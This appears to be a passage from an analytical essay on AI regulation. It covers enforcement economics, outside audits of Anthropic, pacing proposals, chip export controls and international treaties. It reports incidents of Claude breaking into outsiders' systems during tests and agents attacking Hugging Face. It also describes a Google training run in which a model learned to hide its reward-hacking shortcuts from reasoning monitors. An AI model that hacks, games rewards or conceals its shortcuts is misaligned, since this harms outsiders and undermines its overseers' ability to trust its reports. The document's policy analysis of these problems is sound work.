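In the earlier example of two competing companies, any fine above 4 units was enough if a careless company was certain to pay it. If inspectors catch only one violation in five, the fine has to exceed 20 units. In general, if breaking a rule saves a company *g* and inspectors catch it with probability *q*, the fine must be more than *g*/*q*.

Inspectors can also fine careful companies by mistake. Suppose they fine careless companies one time in five and careful companies one time in ten. Being careful then reduces a company's expected fine by only *F*/5 − *F*/10, or *F*/10, so the fine must exceed 40 to make care worthwhile. If inspectors fined careful and careless companies equally often, no fine would give companies a reason to be careful, however large.

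Actual fines look small by this standard. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so with a one-in-five chance of detection the average cost is $200,000. The EU's limit is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion and the average cost $300 million. If obeying the law meant taking a $1 billion precaution, a company that cared only about money would ignore both laws. The European fine would deter it if the chance of detection rose above two thirds. The Californian fine for a single violation would not deter it even if detection were certain, though a court might count many violations, and customers and investors might also punish the company.

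Nobody knows how often inspectors would catch a real violation, but even a developer with full access can miss serious misconduct by its models. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found those records in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in from January.

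Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The original search had therefore found three of the four incidents now known, or 75 per cent. That is an upper estimate, because both searches could have missed others, and a model reviewing the work of similar models may share their blind spots. The rate is also for a company looking for its own mistakes in records it already had, and a government inspector would usually have less information.

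### What METR could learn about Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the best test so far of whether outsiders can check alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is unlikely. Anthropic reasons that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It also expects its monitoring to limit the harm if it is wrong about some of this. One limitation it admits is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

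In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

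The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their conclusion still matters to anyone writing a law. The inspectors could vouch that the models were weak but not that they were aligned, and that kind of reassurance stops holding as the models become more capable.

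More access helped only partly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that it had relied on redacted evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain how to interpret it.

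METR and Anthropic also differed over a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for Anthropic's models of mid-July, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the level Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic chooses that level and had changed it since its previous risk report. If a law required a company to stop at such a threshold, whether the company had broken the law would depend on how a disagreement like this was resolved.

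Critics doubt that METR can be a check on Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

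These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its work still has value. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have published the October review. METR's work also seems to have some influence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it issued an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A government could give inspectors authority by choosing them, paying them and granting them a legal right to stay. But inspectors with plenty of access were still unsure what they were looking at, and that would be harder for a government to fix.

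Legislators can't rely only on developers' own accounts either. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins by Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later withdrew from that position. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

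### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

One of the easiest ways to look for misalignment is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A law might therefore require developers to count how often their models plan to cheat and to reduce that number. Google accidentally discovered a possible effect of doing this.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During training, words about such cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the answers that go with cheating became 26 per cent more common.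 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

Together, the two results suggest that the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. A 26 per cent rise would bring the total to 126 at the end, with about 46 silent. An inspector who counted only words would have reported a large improvement.

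Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and wasn't used in any released model, so the figures might differ for a leading system. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

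A fine could indirectly create the same pressure. If officials fined companies for every suspicious sentence in their models' reasoning, each company would have a strong reason to train those sentences away, and the easiest way to do so might leave the cheating in place. Regulators can avoid some of this by rewarding companies for finding and reporting bad behaviour, and by forbidding them to train on the evidence that inspectors use. Regulators would then also have to check for that kind of training, which can happen unintentionally, as it did at Google.

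### Whether enforcement has to wait for alignment research

A law can't usefully require alignment if nobody can tell an aligned model from one that behaves well only when watched, so researchers have to find a way to tell them apart before legislators can write the rule. This is one reply to Barten, who argued that people worried about extinction should work on regulation first and could leave alignment to industry. In the calculation above, better detection of misalignment raises *q*, and fewer false alarms make every fine more effective.

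Suppose 5 per cent of new models are dangerously misaligned, and a test catches 80 per cent of these but also fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. Of every 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test catches 40 of them and passes the other 10. It also fails 95 of the 950 safe models. Only 40 of the 135 failed models, or about 30 per cent, are then dangerous, so a company whose model failed would have a good argument in court that officials should let it go ahead. If researchers cut the false alarms to 1 per cent of safe models, about 81 per cent of the failed models would be dangerous, and a ban would be much easier to defend.

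This reply is convincing for a law that requires models to be aligned, or one that lets officials forbid only the models that fail a test. It does not apply to every rule. An official can check whether a company has filed a report, waited a set number of days or exceeded a compute limit without knowing anything about a model's aims. Barten uses "regulation" mostly to mean denying access to advanced AI, which belongs with these simpler rules.

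But the simpler rules don't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. They hold back both, so companies and voters will object more strongly. A government that can't measure alignment has to choose between a weak rule about paperwork and a very broad rule about capability or compute. Alignment research, particularly research into detecting misalignment, could make a rule between these two possible.

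### Amodei's plan for a speed limit

The heads of the leading companies proposed new rules in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

Three of the five principles concern procedure. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The other two principles come closer to prohibitions. One is a "speed limit" that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The other would control the pace of frontier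 development itself, and the plan would let the government block risky training.

Amodei rejects a general pause, which he considers impossible and also undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next, and that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose. This is consistent with the two-company example, since waiting lets rivals catch up only if they don't wait too.

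How much a wait would help depends on what people do with the time. In Gan's model of the race between laboratories, a year of safety research cuts the danger to a little over a third of its original level. If the danger falls by the same proportion each day, a 14-day wait would cut it by about 4 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about 15 to 22 per cent. These figures rest on Gan's assumptions, and would be too high if companies spent the wait making their models more capable instead of doing safety research.

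An inspector could check whether a company observed a waiting period more easily than whether its model was aligned, because computer records show when people and programs began using a model. But officials would have to define a "much stronger" model and decide what counts as helping to build another. If engineers used the new model to repair ordinary software that also ran the training machines, the company could plausibly claim that it had obeyed.

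### OpenAI's limits and the yardstick for them

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead want the laboratories to agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limit would rise in steps, and nobody could take the next step without showing adequate safeguards.

Such an agreement needs a common measure of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word or part of a word in a passage, the model gives a probability to the one that comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower figures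 mean better prediction, so a limit would forbid models below a certain perplexity.

This has some advantages as a legal standard. It is a single number that an inspector can calculate quickly from a secret set of texts, and without its developer's help, a model can't easily hide how well it predicts text. It measures capability rather than alignment, and in METR's experience capability is easier to judge.

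Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

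Practice of this kind can also teach models to exploit a scoring system, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they attacked Hugging Face. A limit on perplexity might therefore encourage the sort of training most likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Regulators could reduce the problem by combining several measures, including hidden tests of practical skills, though developers would then have more to dispute. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to slow AI down at all, and harder still to get every leading developer to agree on a method.

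### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Terry writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

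The strongest evidence for the charge is a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz thought it was better than a rival bill in some ways and worse in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin complained that it also seemed to set a very high bar for the government to block a company's systems. A company that helps write a weak national law that replaces stricter state laws gains from regulation, even if it sincerely wants some.

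Amodei answered that Anthropic had played a key part in SB 53 when this was politically dangerous, had argued for a stronger version than the one California passed, and had made other sacrifices for safety. He agreed that the company could have handled the draft bill better. His later plan appears to leave states more room to set stricter rules, since Parekh describes it as a federal floor and not a ceiling.

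A speed limit is also a poor way to protect a leading company. If leading American companies wait two or three months between models and foreign developers don't, the wait would use up much of a lead that most estimates put at four to seven months. The charge is more plausible for audits and embedded evaluators, because their cost is a bigger burden for a small company, though a revenue threshold like those in the state laws would remove most of that burden. A rule that benefits Anthropic could still make a takeover less likely, but the charge is a good reason for officials to choose the inspectors and thresholds themselves.

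*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, and that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They may still face opposition from the White House.

### What experts expected of such laws

RAND asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy which measures would do most to make developers prevent a catastrophe (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). In three rounds, in January and February 2025, the experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measure were. The study used the Delphi method, which lets experts revise their opinions between rounds after seeing what the others think.

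The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the end they had become more sceptical that most were feasible. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. They thought mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on what states, companies and other organisations can do without it. They recommend well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

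The preference for disclosure makes sense because misalignment is hard to detect from outside. A company's staff know far more than an inspector, so paying or protecting people who reveal problems may raise the chance of detection more cheaply than sending in auditors. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply the same idea.

The low ranking of stricter laws is weaker evidence. The experts were partly predicting what politicians would accept, and they answered well before the break-in at Hugging Face. Illinois has since made yearly audits compulsory, although the experts ranked mandatory audits among the least promising measures. They may also have marked some measures down because they thought them undesirable and others only because they thought them unlikely to pass. A measure that politicians won't adopt this year could still work best if they adopt it later. Voluntary standards are easy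 to adopt mainly because companies that dislike them can ignore them.

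## Control of chips and international agreements

Even a government that can't measure alignment could control who gets the chips to build powerful AI. This is roughly what Barten means by regulation, and it is the most serious alternative to alignment research for preventing a takeover. If states could deny chips to every builder they considered unsafe, few groups could build a dangerous system, and the second premise of the weakest-link argument would be false.

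### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to focus on compute. One is that large training runs are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In 2023, only about 140 data centres worldwide could use more than 100 megawatts. Another reason is that the owner of a chip can keep other people from using it, whereas nobody can take back a training method after publishing it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

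Officials can also count chips and calculate their computing power. Finally, very few companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics chips (GPUs) in data centres. Nvidia now has more competition. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own AI chips, shipped by Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026, together had as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers often use as a unit of compute.

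An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might average 40 per cent of that during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, would take about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Few organisations have that many chips, and hiding them would be hard.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security now considers these sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers must meet strict conditions, such as independent testing in the United States and checks on customers.

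Congress may soon tighten the rules for newer chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. None is law yet, but one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

These controls depend on where a buyer is based, not on how carefully it aligns its systems. An American company with a poor safety record can buy as many chips as it can afford. The controls help show whether states can deny chips to a determined buyer, but no government yet uses them to stop unsafe builders wherever they are based.

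### How many chips reach China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its best guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gave an estimate of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.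 The combined figure is somewhat higher than an earlier estimate of 452,000 by the newsletter ChinaTalk, but well within that estimate's range.

Trade statistics also suggest a lot of smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts, roughly enough power for a million H100s. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) lists university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia among the likely routes.

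Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is fairly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 3 per cent of the world's compute, but that could still be enough for several dangerous projects. If one project needed 29,000 H100s, the authorities would have had to stop more than 95 per cent of the estimated smuggling to keep that many out of China.

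Smuggled chips may be less useful than this suggests, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and many sellers deal in dozens or hundreds. But some alleged schemes were much larger. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company.

It can be hard to tell whether chips are missing. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia initially found about 86,000 of them. It later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

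### Reporting thresholds and customer checks

A government could also require developers to report large training runs, as the EU does. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set an American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer can avoid such a threshold legally by training more efficiently, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, or illegally by under-reporting. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring reports from both cloud companies and developers so that officials could compare them.

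Cloud companies could also check their customers. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent restricted chips legally if the chips were outside China and belonged to a company based elsewhere. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because the bureau considers smuggling through those countries especially likely.

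"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so a Chinese customer can rent about 760 H100s from one data centre without triggering the rule. On the assumptions above, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 38 days, or one the size of Kimi K2.5's in just over seven months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years.

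A customer could try to evade the rule by renting from several data centres or using a front company. The rule counts data centres together if they work as one, but officials have to find out that they do. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

It is too early to know how well the rule works, since data centres already serving Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence. But Nvidia has reportedly already told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have suspended loans for some data centres. This supports the view that a government can have a large effect by pressuring a few companies.

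### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have a way to show whether they had gone to a forbidden country. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could do the tracking.

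One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message that only it can answer and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the computer sending the message is in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, the chip can't be on the mainland. A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be busy.

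The bill lets the Commerce Department choose other methods, including inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections might give owners time to move incriminating items before inspectors arrive. She also thinks the deadline of one year after the bill becomes law is far too long. Nvidia has announced its own tracking requirement. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to run Nvidia's monitoring software.

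Location checks would not find chips that smugglers have already disconnected from the internet. They also would not show what a chip is doing, so a chip could be where its owner said it was and still be training a dangerous model.

### Limits built into the hardware

A more ambitious approach is to make chips that block forbidden work. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting the connections between chips, so that people could use them in small groups but not link thousands for a large training run. They also discuss chips that an authority could disable remotely, and systems in which several parties must approve a risky run.

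These are mostly still proposals, so there is little evidence about how people would evade them. Sastry and colleagues say that some ideas for governing compute need fundamental research first. A chip's owner can also spend years trying to break its protections, and if one person publishes a method, others can copy it.

Nvidia has already designed weaker chips to comply with export rules. One of them, the H20, was popular in China until the United States restricted it in April 2025. But making a chip weaker does not enable it to detect a dangerous training run, and buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

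### A threshold that has to keep falling

Better training methods make every limit on compute less effective. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and efficiency improves threefold each year. After three years, developers could train an equally capable model with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations (10²⁶ ÷ 3³). A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover that model.

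The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of past progress by Ho and colleagues. Other rates give very different results:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10²³ | 230 |

Epoch AI's more recent estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall can't replace the threefold rate, because it measures the cost of using a model, not training one. For training, the earlier comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-4 implies a minimum gain of about 1.6-fold a year. The true gain must have been larger, because Kimi K2.5 is also more capable.

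If inspectors can reliably find any group of more than *N* H100s, a secret builder would have to wait about log(29,000/*N*) ÷ log(3) years to train a model that takes 29,000 of them today. That is about three years if *N* is 1,000, and almost seven if *N* is 16. Chip controls can therefore delay secret development of a given ability, but they can't prevent it permanently unless progress in training methods stops. A sudden discovery could also shorten the delay. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design used in today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

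### Training a model and running a public one

Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that a government has to control development as well as use, because it would struggle to find every computer running a dangerous model. The effectiveness of compute controls depends on which of the four stages a system has reached.

| Stage | What authorities can do by controlling compute |
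|---|---|
| In training | Deny the developer chips or stop the run |
| Running on the developer's machines | Order the developer or its cloud company to switch it off |
| Weights published or stolen | Stop some large deployments, but miss many small ones |
| Out of control | Make more chips harder to get, and perhaps locate the machines it uses |

Like alignment research, compute control works best in the first two stages, but it has some value in the last. A register of chips could show the authorities which data centres to inspect or disconnect. Identifying them was one of the hardest problems in the emergencies Vermeer studied. However, the register would not include every hijacked office computer.

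The third stage is the biggest gap. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A government that let people own 16 H100s without supervision would therefore let them run a very large published model. To prevent this, it would have to control who may use much smaller machines, or stop dangerous models from being published.

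### MIRI's draft treaty

One country's export controls do not directly limit what AI developers may build, at home or abroad. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, propose a treaty that would apply to everyone. They think an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both the US and China might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

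Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover new models trained with less computation than some that people already use. People could keep using existing models.

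Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. This limit fits the other two because 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, but about five years to reach 10²⁴.

Governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, intelligence agencies, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would then visit the monitored facilities to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones.

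One objection is that finding old chips is unnecessary because new ones will soon outnumber them. If the compute sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2024, chips sold up to now will provide only about 6 per cent of total compute in three years. Scher and colleagues reply that the amount of hidden compute matters, not its share of the total. This is a good reply, because better training methods would let the same hidden chips achieve more.

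For the same reason, the draft bans some AI research. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years 16 H100s could train in about 67 days a model that would have taken them five years at the start. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. A few people working privately on an idea would be much harder to find than a data centre.

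If a country or company broke the rules, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to disrupt the project. The draft depends on the strongest countries being willing to act, but it doesn't require countries to trust one another.

The halt might last decades. One possible condition for ending it is that alignment researchers have spent years showing they can solve the relevant problems. Even under this plan, building superintelligence safely would require alignment research. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they accept that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones later.

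### Sabotage as a deterrent

States might restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country trying to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from a secret cyberattack that spoils a training run to an air strike on a data centre.

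Countries have reason to fear a rival's AI whether or not it is aligned. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, other countries would still have to fear what it could do with the AI. Better alignment might therefore do little to reassure rivals. It might even make them act sooner, because a controllable superintelligence would be a more useful weapon.

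The greatest danger is escalation. Suppose a country expects to lose 100 units if its rival's project succeeds and 20 if it sabotages the project and the rival retaliates. It should sabotage the project once it thinks the chance of success is above 20 per cent. But the rival doesn't know these numbers, so it might pass that threshold without meaning to. The first country might also mistake ordinary commercial research for a threat and start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

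Those measures would help against large, visible projects, but less so if a country spread its work over many hidden sites or a small company needed only a thousand chips. Hendrycks and colleagues rely partly on sabotage, but they also want states to track chips and guard model weights so that terrorists can't get dangerous systems. A country that copied its weights to several places before an attack could resume work fairly quickly, so deterrence by sabotage would probably work best before training finished.

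### The Paris Call

The agreements that states have signed are much weaker. In November 2026, a small group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised some outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents.

Shared alerts could be useful, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed warning signs for weeks beforehand. But the Paris Call sets no common limits on risk and does not stop anyone from getting the means to build a dangerous system. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

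### Whether states would keep an agreement

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions that together make cooperation very difficult: (1) there are several independent actors; (2) each can either hold back or compete, and competing harms the others; (3) each does better by competing, whatever the others do; (4) all would be better off if everyone held back; and (5) agreements are hard to enforce. The earlier example of two careless companies meets the first four conditions, and Dasdan argues that AI development has the same structure if its payoffs are similar.

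Governing transformative AI scores worse than climate change or nuclear weapons on Dasdan's index of how severe such problems are. The index is only a rough guide because it rests on judgements about each condition. Dasdan also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly expanded their use of drones despite international talks about governing such weapons.

However, rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes cooperate. Suppose two states face the same payoffs as the two companies every year. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 7 if both compete, and a state that cheats alone gets 14. Each promises to hold back until the other cheats, and then to compete for ever. If the rivalry has a chance *d* of continuing after each year, holding back is worth 10/(1 − *d*) in total, while cheating is worth 14 + 7*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is better if *d* is above 4/7, or about 57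 per cent.

This assumes that the other state discovers cheating within a year. If it takes four years, the cheating state collects 14 each year until then, and *d* has to be above the fourth root of 4/7, or about 87 per cent. Quick detection makes an agreement much easier to keep, which is a good reason for MIRI's draft to emphasize inspection so heavily.

The calculation fails if a secret project could win outright, because nobody would be left to punish the cheater. It would also change if states believed that cheating endangered them. If a state that cheated alone expected only 8 instead of 14, because its own AI might escape, it would prefer to hold back as long as it expected its rival to do the same. The third of Dasdan's conditions would no longer hold, and the main problem would be trust. Research on how likely misalignment is could therefore make a treaty easier to negotiate if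 it showed governments that the danger was large, or harder if it showed that the danger was small.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

A government that controls AI chips can abuse that control. It could deny compute to its critics, read companies' secrets or keep the most powerful AI for itself. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute could threaten privacy, leak sensitive information and concentrate power. They recommend exempting small amounts of compute, using technology that protects privacy, and reviewing the controls regularly.

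Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring training and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first aligned superintelligence. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and alignment works. If either is doubtful, the power that the treaty gives governments is a more certain harm than the concentration of power it avoids.

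The two recommendations also become harder to combine over time. At first, inspectors need to watch only large data centres, and most people would never notice. If training methods keep improving, inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller machines, and more of the dangerous projects will fall under any exemption for small amounts of compute. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor home computers even if it were possible. They would rather restrict AI research before such monitoring becomes necessary, but that would require monitoring scientists instead.

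### How far nuclear weapons are a precedent

People who favour compute control often compare chips with uranium. Both are physical, hard to make and necessary for something dangerous, and international inspectors already visit nuclear facilities. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do now.

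Limiting a technology to a few builders could reduce the risk a lot. In the earlier example, cutting the number of builders from a hundred to nine would reduce the chance of at least one misaligned system from about 63 per cent to less than 9 per cent.

The comparison with nuclear weapons makes AI look easier to control than it is. Businesses buy AI chips in large numbers for ordinary work, so inspectors have far more owners to check and governments give up more by restricting sales. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability also falls by two thirds every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them as often as they like, which a thief can't do with a bomb. Dasdan judges AI less favourable to cooperation than past arms control on most of eight dimensions.

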